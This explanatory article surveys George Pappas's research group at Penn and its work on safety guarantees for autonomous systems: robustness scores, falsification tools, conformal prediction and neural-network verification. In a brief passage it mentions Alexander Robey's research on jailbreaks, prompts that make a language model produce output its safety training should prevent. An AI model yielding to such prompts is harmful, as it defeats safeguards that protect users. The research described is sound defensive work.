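# George J. Pappas's students and postdocs and their work on safe autonomy

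## Pappas's research group and where its members went

George J. Pappas is a control theorist at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) who works on the safety of autonomous systems, which are machines, such as robots and self-driving cars, that sense, decide and act without step-by-step human control. Control theory is the mathematics of choosing a machine's inputs, such as a throttle setting or a rudder angle, from moment to moment so that the machine does what its designer wants. Pappas is mostly interested in cases where software makes those choices and a wrong one can hurt somebody. The US National Academy of Engineering elected him in 2024 for work on "safety-critical cyber-physical systems" (Wojcik 2024, *George Pappas Elected to the National Academy of Engineering*). Cyber-physical systems are physical machines controlled by computers.

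Pappas trained in both control theory and computer science. He received his doctorate from Berkeley in 1998, according to European Forum Alpbach's *George J. Pappas*. His adviser there was the control theorist Shankar Sastry. He then did a postdoc with Rajeev Alur, a computer scientist who works on mathematical proofs about software. Academic Tree's *George J. Pappas*, a crowd-sourced genealogy of researchers, dates the postdoc to 1999–2000. He has been a professor at Penn since 2000. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *George J. Pappas*, he became deputy dean for research in 2008 and chair of the electrical and systems engineering department in 2012. He is now an associate dean.

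In *Mentor the Researcher, Not the Research* (2017), Pappas wrote that he had mentored more than 30 students and postdocs at Penn and that almost all of them had become professors. In his current biography, the number is more than 50, now on faculties around the world. Both counts are his own, and "mentored" can cover both a doctoral student he advised for six years and a postdoc he supervised jointly with a colleague.

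The essay also describes how Pappas prefers to mentor. He starts from the student and looks for "the right project for the student, not the right student for the project". In what he calls project-centric mentoring, a professor instead wins money for a project and recruits students to carry it out. His approach was possible because the group had about 15 people and money from several agencies, so there was usually more than one project to choose from. He told Scheffler (2025), in *George Pappas Receives IEEE Kirchmayer Award*, that he took the model from Sastry, who combined a strong scientific vision with exceptional students. As one would expect from this approach, people from the group have gone on to work on different subjects. Georgios Fainekos works on temporal logic, Mahyar Fazlyab and Radoslav Ivanov on neural networks, Yiannis Kantaros on robot planning, Lars Lindemann on statistical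 guarantees and Alexander Robey on attacks against language models. All six study how to know that a machine will behave safely before it is deployed.

### One car and one speed limit

A car's cruise-control program reads the speed once a second and sets the throttle, which changes the speed the program reads next. A controller and the machine it steers form a *closed loop*, because each affects the other's next step. A program that looks sensible by itself can overreact to its own corrections, making the car speed up, brake and speed up again. Inspecting the program alone wouldn't reveal this, because the behaviour also depends on how the car responds.

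Suppose the program aims for 45 km/h, and write *e* for the gap between the actual speed and 45. Each second the controller removes half the gap, while hills and wind push the speed up or down by some amount *w*. So:

*next e* = 0.5 × *e* + *w*

Suppose that *w* is never more than 2 km/h in either direction, and that the car starts within 4 km/h of its target speed. After one second the gap is at most 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4 km/h. The same calculation applies to every later second, so the speed never exceeds 49 km/h at any reading. This is a *worst-case guarantee*, because it holds for every possible sequence of hills and gusts within this limit, including sequences that no test driver would ever meet.

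The weak point is the assumption that a push changes the car's speed by at most 2 km/h. If a steep hill can push by 3 km/h, the same argument only limits the gap to 6 and the speed to 51, which is too high. The car can actually go too fast in this case, since three full pushes in a row take it from 45 to 48, then 49.5, then 50.25. A worst-case guarantee depends on the accuracy of both the model of the car and the bound on outside disturbances.

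"Keep to the limit" is also too vague for a proof. Does a half-second at 51 count? What about the moment after the car passes a sign with a lower limit? A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, and the people in this group usually write theirs in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time. Two operators do most of the work:

- "Always *p*" is true of a run, from a given moment on, if *p* holds at that moment and at every later one. For the car: always (speed ≤ 50).
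- "Eventually *p*" is true if *p* holds at that moment or at some later one. For a car that comes off a motorway at 100 km/h: eventually (speed ≤ 50).

You can define each operator using the other and "not", since "always *p*" means the same as "not eventually not-*p*". You can also nest the operators, and their order affects the meaning. "Always eventually (speed ≤ 50)" allows the car to speed any number of times, provided it keeps returning to the limit or below. If the rule is "eventually always (speed ≤ 50)", the car can speed for a while but must at some point stop speeding for good.

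"Always" and "eventually" also differ in how they can be tested. A single reading of 51 refutes "always (speed ≤ 50)", but no finite recording can refute an "eventually" with no deadline, because the car might still slow down later. Engineers therefore add deadlines that a recording can check, as in "always, if the car passes a 30 sign, then eventually, within 5 seconds, speed ≤ 30". The result is still only a yes or a no, so under a limit of 50, a run that peaks at 49.9 gets the same yes as one that peaks at 35. The robustness score, which Fainekos helped to develop, measures the size of that margin.

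So far the controller is simple enough to write down. Suppose the car also has a camera and a neural network that reads speed-limit signs. The network is a *learned component*: its behaviour comes from training data, and nobody wrote the rules by which it tells a 50 from an 80. If it misreads 1% of images, how unsafe the car is depends on the rest of the closed loop. At ten images a second, a one-minute drive with a sign always in view produces 600 images and about six misreadings. If the car responds slowly and each misreading lasts a tenth of a second, its speed hardly changes. If the car keeps the last limit it read until the next sign, a single misreading at the wrong moment can have it doing 80 through a village. A good score on a set of photographs is therefore weak evidence that the car is safe.

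The worst-case argument now needs a bound on the network's mistakes to replace the earlier 2 km/h. Fazlyab and Ivanov both work on proving such bounds. But a proof about a network must specify exactly which inputs it covers, and nobody has an equation that describes every photograph of a 50 sign in the rain.

The alternative is to test-drive the car and count the drives that break the limit. If the car keeps to the limit on all of 1,000 test drives, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of drives break it, because if the true share were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 clean drives would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. This is a *statistical guarantee*. It requires no equation for the car and no bound on the hills, and it holds even if the network is opaque.

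A rate of 0.3% is one drive in 333, so a car that makes two trips a day could break the limit every five or six months and still be within the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that future drives come from the same mix of roads, weather and traffic as the test drives, so a thousand clean drives in July are weak evidence of safety in January. Lindemann's main tool, conformal prediction, gives a more refined statistical guarantee but faces the same difficulty. The difficulty is greater for jailbreaks, which Robey studies. These are prompts that make a language model produce what its safety training should prevent, and the people who write them deliberately search for the rare cases in which the model fails.

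The choice of guarantee depends on which assumption is easier to believe. For cruise control on a well-understood car, assuming a limit on how steep the hills are seems fairly safe. For a camera in city traffic, it is hard to see what the limit would be, so counting looks better.

### Who trained whom

Only two of the six, Fainekos and Robey, earned their doctorates under Pappas. Fazlyab, Kantaros and Lindemann joined him as postdocs after earning doctorates in other groups, and Ivanov is best described as a close collaborator. The group also included Hadas Kress-Gazit, a doctoral student who finished in the same year as Fainekos, and Paulo Tabuada, a postdoc in 2002–2003 who is now a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles.

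| Person | Relation to Pappas | Other advisers | Posts after Penn, latest last | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgios Fainekos | Doctoral student, to 2008 | – | Arizona State University; Toyota's North American research arm | Robustness scores for temporal logic |
| Mahyar Fazlyab | Postdoc, from 2018 | Victor Preciado (doctorate, Penn, 2013–2018) | Johns Hopkins University | Proving bounds on neural networks |
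| Radoslav Ivanov | Co-author at Penn | Insup Lee (doctorate, Penn) | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | Verifying neural network controllers |
| Yiannis Kantaros | Postdoc, around 2019 | Michael Zavlanos (doctorate, Duke); Insup Lee (postdoc) | Washington University in St. Louis | Robot planning with temporal logic |
| Lars Lindemann | Postdoc, from 2020 | Dimos Dimarogonas (doctorate, KTH Stockholm, 2020) | University of Southern California; ETH Zurich | Conformal prediction for safety |
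| Alexander Robey | Doctoral student, 2018–2024 | Hamed Hassani (doctorate, Penn); Zico Kolter (postdoc) | Carnegie Mellon University and Gray Swan AI, both to May 2026 | Jailbreaks and defences against them |

Fazlyab, Ivanov, Kantaros and Lindemann lead academic groups. Fainekos works in industry, having left a faculty post to do so. Robey leads no group.

Fainekos is the most senior of the six academically. He had a single adviser for his doctorate and has worked on the same subject ever since. He has kept publishing academic papers since moving to Toyota. The dblp bibliography *Lars Lindemann* lists several from 2024 and 2025 that he wrote with Lindemann, who arrived at Penn twelve years after Fainekos finished there.

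Robey's two doctoral advisers were Pappas and Hassani, who works on machine learning and optimisation. Their influence is nearly impossible to tell apart, because both are authors on the same ten of the fifteen conference papers Robey lists on his CV. The other five include several on control with Nikolai Matni and Stephen Tu, three of them also with Lindemann. After Penn, Robey went to Carnegie Mellon as a postdoc under Zico Kolter and consulted for Gray Swan AI, an AI security company. His CV lists both positions as running from September 2024 to May 2026, and none after that.

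Fazlyab was already at Penn when he started working with Pappas. His doctoral adviser, Victor Preciado, studied networks such as epidemics, social ties and power grids. Fazlyab finished in 2018, stayed on as a postdoc, and by 2019 had published a paper on neural networks with Robey, Hassani, Pappas and the control theorist Manfred Morari. Robey was then about a year into his doctorate, so the project brought together a postdoc and a new student from different advisers. Pappas would presumably approve of this, since his 2017 essay is about fitting projects to people, and he told Scheffler that a good research environment also lets students, postdocs and visitors mentor one another.

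Lindemann brought his subject to the group from KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. His 2020 thesis there was on planning and control under signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities, such as speed, that vary over time. He published his first paper with Pappas that year, with his KTH adviser, Dimos Dimarogonas, as the third author. The conformal prediction papers started two years later, in 2022. He then took a faculty post at the University of Southern California. He is now at ETH Zurich, according to Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' *Lars Lindemann*. ScholarLink's *Dr. Lars Lindemann*, an aggregator's profile, lists him as an assistant professor there and head of the Algorithmic Systems Theory Laboratory.

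An old University of Pennsylvania page for Insup Lee's laboratory lists Kantaros as a postdoc under both Lee and Pappas. Lee is a computer scientist who works on the reliability of embedded software, such as the software in cars and medical devices. Kantaros was already connected to Pappas through Michael Zavlanos, his doctoral adviser at Duke University, who had been a doctoral student of Pappas in the same 2008 cohort as Fainekos and Kress-Gazit.

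Ivanov is the most doubtful entry on a list of Pappas's students and postdocs, because his doctoral adviser was Lee. He and Pappas did write more than one paper together. The University of Pennsylvania's repository listing *Pappas, George* includes a 2020 paper on cars and other machines with neural network controllers, by Ivanov, Taylor Carpenter, James Weimer, Alur, Pappas and Lee. Lee's name comes last, where engineers usually put the head of the laboratory. Pappas is last on a 2022 paper about the same kind of controller, after Matthew Cleaveland, Lindemann and Ivanov. Lee and Pappas jointly advised Cleaveland's doctorate, and their laboratories shared so many people in these years that they are easy to mistake for one. Ivanov now has his own group at Rensselaer, where Pappas earned his first two degrees in the early 1990s.

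## Scoring a run against a specification and predicting the score

*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) replaced the yes-or-no verdict on a run with a number called the *robustness score*. Its sign shows whether the run meets the specification, and its size shows how large a disturbance the run can tolerate.

The calculation starts from simple conditions such as "speed < 120". The score of a condition like this is its distance from violation, so it is 30 at a speed of 90 km/h and −5 at 125. The operators then combine these scores:

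- "Not" flips the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "always" takes the smallest over time.
- "Or" takes the larger of two scores, and "eventually" takes the largest over time.

Suppose the specification is "always (speed < 120)" and the car's readings are 90, 105 and 112 km/h. They score 30, 15 and 8, so the run scores 8, the lowest of the three. If a headwind or a faulty sensor shifts every reading by less than 8 km/h, the run still passes. Under "eventually (speed < 120)" the same run would score 30, because it would fail only if all three readings reached 120.

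Fainekos and Pappas proved that this works for every formula in their logic. They measure the distance between two runs by the largest gap between them at any moment. A run's true margin is then its distance from the nearest runs with the opposite verdict. According to the theorem, the score is never larger in size than the true margin:

|score| ≤ |true margin|

Any run that stays less than |score| away from the original therefore gets the same verdict. For example, a run that scores −5 still fails after any disturbance smaller than 5.

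The score can be lower than the true margin, and "or" is one cause. In Example 17 of the paper, a signal stays at 0 forever, and the specification is that it must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The nearest edge of each interval is 1 away, so both conditions score 1, and so does the run. But the signal would have to reach −2 or 2 to leave both intervals, so the true margin is 2. "Always (*x* ≥ 0 or *x* ≤ 0)" is impossible to violate, yet the same signal scores 0 on it. If a specification uses only "and" and "always", the score of a passing run equals its true margin, so the 8 in the speed example is exact.

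The score also doesn't account for disturbances in timing. For example, a car that must slow to 30 within 5 seconds scores 10 if it reaches 20 just before the deadline, even though a one-second delay could make it fail.

### Searching for a run that fails

Because the score is a number, an optimiser can try to lower it. *Falsification* is the search for an input that makes a system violate its specification. The optimiser picks an input, such as a throttle setting for each second of a drive. A simulator runs the car with that input, the tool scores the run, and the optimiser uses the score to pick the next input. The search stops at the first negative score, and the engineer can replay the failing run.

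Fainekos and Pappas co-wrote a 2010 paper on this kind of search, and in 2011 Fainekos and three colleagues published S-TaLiRo, a falsification tool for the engineering software MATLAB. *PSY-TaLiRo* (Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes its Python successor, which Fainekos also worked on. The tool needs only a system's inputs and outputs, so it can test a neural network as easily as a hand-written controller. Thibeault's team connected it to PX4, an autopilot for small drones, and tested requirements such as staying out of forbidden zones.

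*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven falsification tools with random search, which ignores the score. The tools' developers, including Fainekos, are among the report's authors. Each tool had ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The teams ran the tools on their own machines and submitted the inputs they found, and the organisers checked most of these independently.

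One requirement, AT1, is that a simulated car with an automatic gearbox must stay below 120 for its first 20 seconds, whatever the driver does with the throttle and brake. Neither random search nor PSY-TaLiRo found a violation in any of ten trials. FReaK, a tool from another group, found one in all ten, after an average of 4.8 simulations. FReaK uses a few simulations to fit a simpler model of the car and computes that model's *reachable set*, which is every state it can reach from its starting states. It then finds the lowest-scoring run in this set, tries the same input on the full simulation, and refits the model if the car meets the requirement.

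PSY-TaLiRo's zero is a bit misleading because its entry split a budget of 1,500 simulations among all ten requirements for the car, while other tools could run that many for each. Part-X, a different search algorithm in the same toolbox, found a violation of AT1 in all ten trials, after an average of 34.9 simulations. So the score was good enough to guide a search to the violation, and the failure came from the search algorithm or its budget.

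On another requirement, AT6a, random search and PSY-TaLiRo both succeeded in every trial, but random search needed 74.4 simulations on average and PSY-TaLiRo needed 187.4. The rule is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car must stay below 35 for the first 4. To break it, a drive has to combine low revs with high speed. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the score is the larger of two numbers:

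score = max(peak revs − 3,000, 35 − peak speed)

Suppose the revs peak at 3,400 and the speed at 30. The two numbers are 400 and 5, so the score is 400. Raising the speed to 34 brings the car much closer to breaking its speed limit but leaves the score at 400. The optimiser gets no information about speed until the revs come down. This is the *scale problem*, in which a quantity with large numbers can hide one with small numbers. It may explain part of PSY-TaLiRo's result, and it can't affect random search.

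ForeSee, another of the seven tools, avoids comparing revs with speed. It tries to lower the score of one part of the specification at a time, and for the other parts it uses only whether they are satisfied. A tree search decides which part to work on next. ForeSee needed 56.8 simulations on AT6a, and it also beat random search on two similar requirements. But on the requirement that combines all three, it needed 133.7 simulations, while random search needed 58.8. With only ten trials each, some of these differences could be due to chance.

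Khandait and colleagues declared no winner. None of the tools found a violation in SB2, one of the new test models. SB2 may be safe, or the searches may have been too weak to find a violation, and falsification alone can't determine which.

### Predicting how a run will end

Falsification takes place before a machine is deployed. Once the car is on the road, it is more urgent to know whether the current drive is about to go wrong. A neural network can predict the next few seconds, and the predicted run is easy to score, but the prediction may be inaccurate. *Conformal prediction* uses the predictor's past errors to compute an error bound that holds with a chosen probability.

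To use it, an engineer sets aside some runs that played no part in training the predictor. These are the *calibration data*. The engineer measures the predictor's error on each of the *n* runs, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and chooses an acceptable failure probability δ. The bound is the error at this position in the list:

position = (*n* + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

For 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the bound is the 90th smallest error. If the new run comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. If the position is greater than *n*, there are too few runs and the bound is infinite.

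This argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the new run in among the calibration runs would make no statistical difference. It holds for any kind of predictor, whether or not its errors follow a bell curve. Kantaros, for example, has applied conformal prediction to language models that plan for robots.

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022), by Lindemann, Qin, Pappas and colleagues, applies the method to robustness scores. It defines the error as the predicted score minus the true score, so a large error means the prediction was too optimistic. Suppose the 90th smallest of the 99 errors is 5, and the predicted score for the current drive is 8. Then with 90% probability the true score is at least 8 − 5 = 3, which means the car will keep to the limit. If the predicted score were 4, the true score could be as low as −1, which would be a reason to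 slow down.

They tested this on a simulated F-16 fighter that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, the bound held on 96 of 100 test flights, and no flight that the method cleared broke the rule. They also tested it on two neural network controllers that steered a car through a long bend in CARLA, a driving simulator, with only 200 calibration runs. The bound held on 95 of 100 drives for each controller. One drive that the method had cleared strayed too far from the middle of the lane, which is consistent with a 95% guarantee.

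### Planning around pedestrians

A car can also use the error bound to choose its route. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), Lindemann, Cleaveland, Pappas and colleagues used a network to predict where pedestrians would walk. They drew a circle around each predicted position, with the conformal bound as its radius. The planner looks for a route that keeps a safe distance from every circle. The car drives the first step of that route, then predicts and plans again.

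The CARLA experiment used 2,600 recorded runs with four pedestrians at an intersection: 1,000 for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of the 100 tests, and the theorem allows a 5% chance of this.

The result is weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks, because the experiment departed from the theorem in several ways. A 30-second drive with two steps a second has 60 steps, but Lindemann and colleagues computed the circles for only 30 because they had too little calibration data. They also let the planner break the distance rule slightly when it found no route that satisfied the rule. When the radius for a given look-ahead varied over the drive, they used the smallest value.

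The shortage of data arises because the method divides δ among the time steps. A drive is safe only if the bound holds at all 20 steps, and the chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing. With δ = 0.05, each step therefore gets 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The bound for each step is the error at position (*n* + 1) × 0.9975, rounded up, in the sorted list, so the list is too short unless *n*, the number of calibration runs, is at least 399. Even with 399, the bound is the largest error in the set. A single step with δ = 0.05 would need only 19 runs.

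Splitting δ also makes the circles larger than they need to be, which can make a car take longer routes or find no route. In a simpler simulation with three pedestrians and 20 steps, all the predictions stayed within their bounds in 498 of 500 test runs, or 99.6%, when the target was 95%.

Later work avoids splitting δ by using only the largest error over all the steps of each run. A bound that covers this error also covers the others, so the method can use all of δ, and 19 runs are again enough. The drawback is that every step gets the same radius. Predictions for the next half-second are usually much better than predictions for ten seconds ahead, but both get a circle large enough for the worst step.

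### What the probability leaves out

The 90% in a conformal guarantee is an average over possible sets of calibration data as well as over new runs. If many engineers each collect 99 calibration runs, their bounds hold 90% of the time on average, but an engineer who happens to draw easy runs may get a bound that holds only 85% of the time. The typical deviation is about 3 percentage points with 99 runs and 1 point with 1,000, so collecting more calibration data helps. An engineer can also use a higher percentile of the errors. With 1,000 runs, using roughly the 94th percentile instead of the 90th gives 95% confidence that the bound holds at least 90% of the time.

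Even with more data, the guarantee is still an average over new runs. If one drive in ten is wet, a bound that holds on 95% of dry drives and 45% of wet ones holds on 90% overall. The overall figure therefore greatly overstates how safe a passenger is in the rain.

A more serious problem is that the theorem in the pedestrian paper assumes the car's actions don't change how people walk. Lindemann and colleagues argued that this is roughly true of a car that drives cautiously. But smaller circles let the car drive closer to people, who react to it. Their movements then no longer match the calibration data, so the guarantee fails.

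Lindemann's group at ETH Zurich has since worked on this problem with researchers at Penn. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, change the car's behaviour in stages. The car starts with circles large enough to be safe and collects new data while driving that way. The new data give a conformal bound *q*, usually smaller than the current radius. Switching straight to *q* would be unsafe, because the change might make people behave differently. So the method adds a margin for their reaction, in proportion to the change in radius:

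*new radius* = *q* + κ × (*old radius* − *new radius*)

Here κ is the most people's paths can shift per metre of change in the radius. Solving for the new radius gives (*q* + κ × *old radius*) / (1 + κ). In a test with simulated drones, the starting radius was 8 metres, *q* was 1.31 and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was (1.31 + 4.8) / 1.6, or about 3.8 metres. After a few more rounds, the radius settled at around 1 metre.

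In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, the pedestrian stayed inside the region the method predicted at the target rate of 90%. With recalibration each time but no extra margin, the pedestrian left the region in almost every run in the early rounds. The drone test is less informative because even the methods without the margin had no collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones, which had also learned to avoid collisions.

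The method's weak point is κ, the limit on how strongly a pedestrian reacts. A programmer knows this limit in a simulation, but it is hard to see how anyone would establish it for real people. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow κ to be estimated from data, though their proof relies on a true upper bound. Their proof that the radius converges also requires κ to be below 1/3, but the drone test used 0.6. Relying on κ also brings back a worst-case assumption about other people, which conformal prediction was attractive for avoiding.

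*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a robot that falls slightly short of its 99% safety target. The paper attributes this to an imperfect learned estimate of the safety margin, and predicts that the robot will perform worse if people behave differently from the recorded data.

Changing a controller can invalidate its calibration even when no other people are present. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which a machine must keep its position *x* at or above 0. The learned model predicts that a positive input raises *x*, but a positive input actually lowers it. During calibration, the controller always applies the same negative input, so *x* rises and every run is safe. The engineer measures the model's error on these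 runs and designs a new controller with a safety margin of that size. Near 0, the new controller applies a positive input to raise *x*, which instead pushes *x* below 0. A larger margin makes the controller push harder in the wrong direction. As in the pedestrian work, the proposed remedy is to recalibrate after every change of controller and to limit how much each change can increase the model's error.

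## Proving bounds on neural networks

Fazlyab and Ivanov use a neural network's weights to prove bounds that hold for every input in a chosen set. With conformal prediction, an engineer can ignore what is inside the network and measure its errors on calibration data. The proofs need no calibration data, but someone has to specify the set of inputs.

A neural network consists of *units* arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds them up, and applies a simple function to the total *x*. The most common function is the ReLU, max(0, *x*), which turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose a network sets a car's throttle from its speed. The problem is to prove that the throttle stays within a safe range for every speed between 40 and 50 km/h. Testing 40, 41, 42 and so on can't prove this, because the output could spike at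 43.7.

An exact answer is possible in principle. Once you know which ReLUs are on (their total input is positive) and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula, and its largest output is easy to find. But 50 units have 2^50 on-off combinations, or about 10^15. Exact solvers skip most of these, though in the worst case their running time still grows exponentially with the network's size.

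### DeepSDP

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, gave up exactness for speed. Their method, DeepSDP, replaces each unit *y* = max(0, *x*) with three conditions:

- *y* ≥ 0
- *y* ≥ *x*
- *y*(*y* − *x*) = 0

The last condition means that *y* is either 0 or *x*, and the other two force it to be the larger of these. Together, the three conditions describe a ReLU exactly. They are also simple enough that the method can build a proof by multiplying them by numbers and adding them up.

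Take a single ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 1, so that 1 − *x*² ≥ 0. Its output obviously can't exceed 1. Here is a proof of the kind that DeepSDP looks for:

1 − *y* = ½(1 − *x*²) − *y*(*y* − *x*) + ½(*x* − *y*)² + ½(1 − *y*)²

If you multiply this out, the two sides agree for all *x* and *y*. On the right, the first term can't be negative because of the limit on the input, the second is 0 for any ReLU, and squares are never negative. So 1 − *y* is at least 0.

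The numbers ½ and −1 in front of the two conditions are *multipliers*. Other multipliers would leave a different remainder in place of the two squares, and the proof works only if the remainder is never negative. A quadratic expression is never negative when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The search for multipliers is therefore a *semidefinite program*, a convex optimisation problem with this kind of condition on a matrix. In a convex problem, every local optimum is also a global one, so a solver can reliably find the best multipliers. It can also search for the smallest output limit the method can prove.

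With more units, there may be no multipliers that prove a bound even though the bound is true. Fazlyab and colleagues measured the gap on random networks with ten inputs, averaging over 100 networks of each depth:

| Hidden layers | True maximum output | DeepSDP's bound | Bound from linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 50.60 |
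| 5 | – | 218.8 | 3,004.9 |

Suppose a two-layer network has exactly these average figures and its output must stay below 2.3. The network is safe, but DeepSDP can't prove it. A failed proof can therefore mean either that the network is unsafe or that the bound is too loose. Showing that the network is unsafe requires finding an input that breaks the limit, which is the purpose of falsification.

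Linear programming, which allows only straight-line conditions, took almost no time in these tests, while DeepSDP took 165 seconds for five layers. The exact solver already took 26 seconds for two layers. The table lists no true values for more than two layers, so it can't be used to tell how much of the 218.8 is looseness.

Fazlyab and colleagues also tried DeepSDP on a closed loop, in which a network with 48 hidden units controlled a simple system with two state variables. Both variables had to stay between −5 and 5. The team used DeepSDP to prove that if both start within 0.65 of zero, they always stay in that range, the same kind of worst-case guarantee as the one for the cruise control. The square of starting states covered by the proof has less than 2% of the area of the permitted square. Not all of the difference is due to DeepSDP, since from some permitted states even the strongest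 allowed input can't keep the system within its limits.

### LipSDP

DeepSDP's bounds apply to one set of inputs at a time. A network's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, covers all inputs at once. Suppose an image classifier gives each label a score and picks the highest. If its Lipschitz constant is at most *L*, its choice can't change until the image has changed by at least

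(*top score* − *second score*) / (√2 × *L*)

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Halving *L* doubles the size of the change that the classifier provably withstands, so a low bound on *L* is useful.

The quick way to get a bound is to multiply together the layers' *norms*, where a layer's norm is the most its weights can magnify a change. The result is usually much too high, because the next layer may cancel the change that one layer magnifies most. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, found tighter upper bounds with a method called LipSDP. It uses the fact that each unit's slope lies between 0 and 1. When the total input to a ReLU rises, the output rises by somewhere between none and all of that amount. A semidefinite program then finds multipliers that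 combine these facts into a bound for the whole network. The order of names suggests that Fazlyab led the work.

Two tiny networks show where LipSDP helps and where it doesn't. One computes the absolute value:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

The network ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) has two layers, each with a norm of √2, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of 2. The true Lipschitz constant is 1. If the input changes by *d*, ReLU(*x*) changes by *s* × *d* and ReLU(−*x*) changes by −*r* × *d*, where *s* and *r* are slopes between 0 and 1. The sum changes by (*s* − *r*) × *d*, which is never larger in size than *d*, so LipSDP gives exactly 1.

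The other network returns its input unchanged:

*x* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*)

Multiplying norms again gives 2, and the true constant is again 1. But the output now changes by (*s* + *r*) × *d*. One ReLU is off whenever the other is on, so *s* and *r* always add up to 1. LipSDP can't use this because it has a separate condition for each unit. Its conditions allow both slopes to be 1 at once, so it also gives 2.

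Limiting the inputs can lower the bound, but the bound then holds only for those inputs. If *x* is always between 1 and 2, then ReLU(*x*) is always on and ReLU(−*x*) is always off, so the slopes must be 1 and 0 and the bound drops to 1. *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming*, a 2021 tutorial by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, describes this local version of the method.

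In the 2019 experiments, LipSDP gave tighter bounds than two earlier methods on networks with five hidden layers that classified handwritten digits. The largest network tested had 500 layers of 100 units, and computing a bound for it took about 12 minutes. To make this feasible, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the bounds for the pieces, which brings back some of the looseness of multiplying norms. Computing a bound for a single layer of 3,000 units, without splitting, also took 12 minutes.

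The paper says that its bounds almost coincide with the true constants, but the evidence for this is weak. It compares the bounds with the norm of the product of the weight matrices, which it treats as a lower limit on the true constant. For one network that returns its input *x*, this norm is 2 and the true constant is 1, so the norm isn't a lower limit in general. LipSDP clearly beat rival methods, but how far its bounds were from the true constants is unknown.

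The paper also contains a mistake in one of its three variants of LipSDP. The first variant has a multiplier for each layer, the second has one for each unit, and the third, which was meant to be more accurate, also couples pairs of units. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that the third variant is invalid. It assumes that if one unit's total rises by more than another's, the first unit's output rises by at least as much as the second's. Suppose one ReLU's total goes from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1. The first total rises by 0.5 more than the second, but the first output stays at 0 while the second rises by 1.

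Pauli and colleagues showed how large the error can be with a two-unit network that approximates a cosine. Its true constant is about 1, but the coupled variant accepts any bound, however close to zero. The other two variants are sound, and the digit comparison and the timings above used only those. DeepSDP also couples units, but it compares their values for a single input, where the unit with the larger total does have an output at least as large. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still cites the faulty lemma when presenting LipSDP.

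### Verisig

When a neural network controls a car, each output affects the next input, so a bound on the network's output doesn't show how the car will behave. In *Verisig* (2018), Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues analysed the whole closed loop. Their method works for networks whose units use the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, or the closely related tanh curve. It doesn't apply directly to ReLUs.

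The sigmoid *s* has a convenient property: its slope at any point is *s*(1 − *s*). This makes it possible to compute a unit's output by running a clock. Start a quantity *g* at 0.5 and let it change at this rate for one unit of imaginary time:

rate of change of *g* = *x* × *g* × (1 − *g*)

When the clock reaches 1, *g* equals the sigmoid of *x*. For *x* = 2, *g* rises from 0.5 to about 0.88. Ivanov and colleagues do this for all the units in a layer at once, then reset the clock and move on to the next layer.

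A network in this form is a *hybrid system*, which switches between modes that each have their own differential equations. Control engineers already describe many machines this way. Verisig combines the network's equations with the machine's and passes the result to Flow\*, an existing program that computes an outer limit on the reachable set. If every state within that limit is safe, the machine is safe.

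One test was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the opposite one. The car earns 100 points for reaching the top and loses points for using power. Programmers usually count the task as solved if the car averages at least 90 points over 100 attempts. Ivanov and colleagues set out to prove that a network with two hidden layers of 16 units would score at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. They split this range into 13 parts because the network behaves very differently at the two ends. Verisig succeeded on 12 of the parts, taking between 8 and 24 minutes on each. It failed on the part from −0.6 to −0.59, and a simulated run from −0.6 scored 88 because the car reached the top but used too much power. They had found a real fault in the network, and they suggested retraining it with more runs from that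 end of the range.

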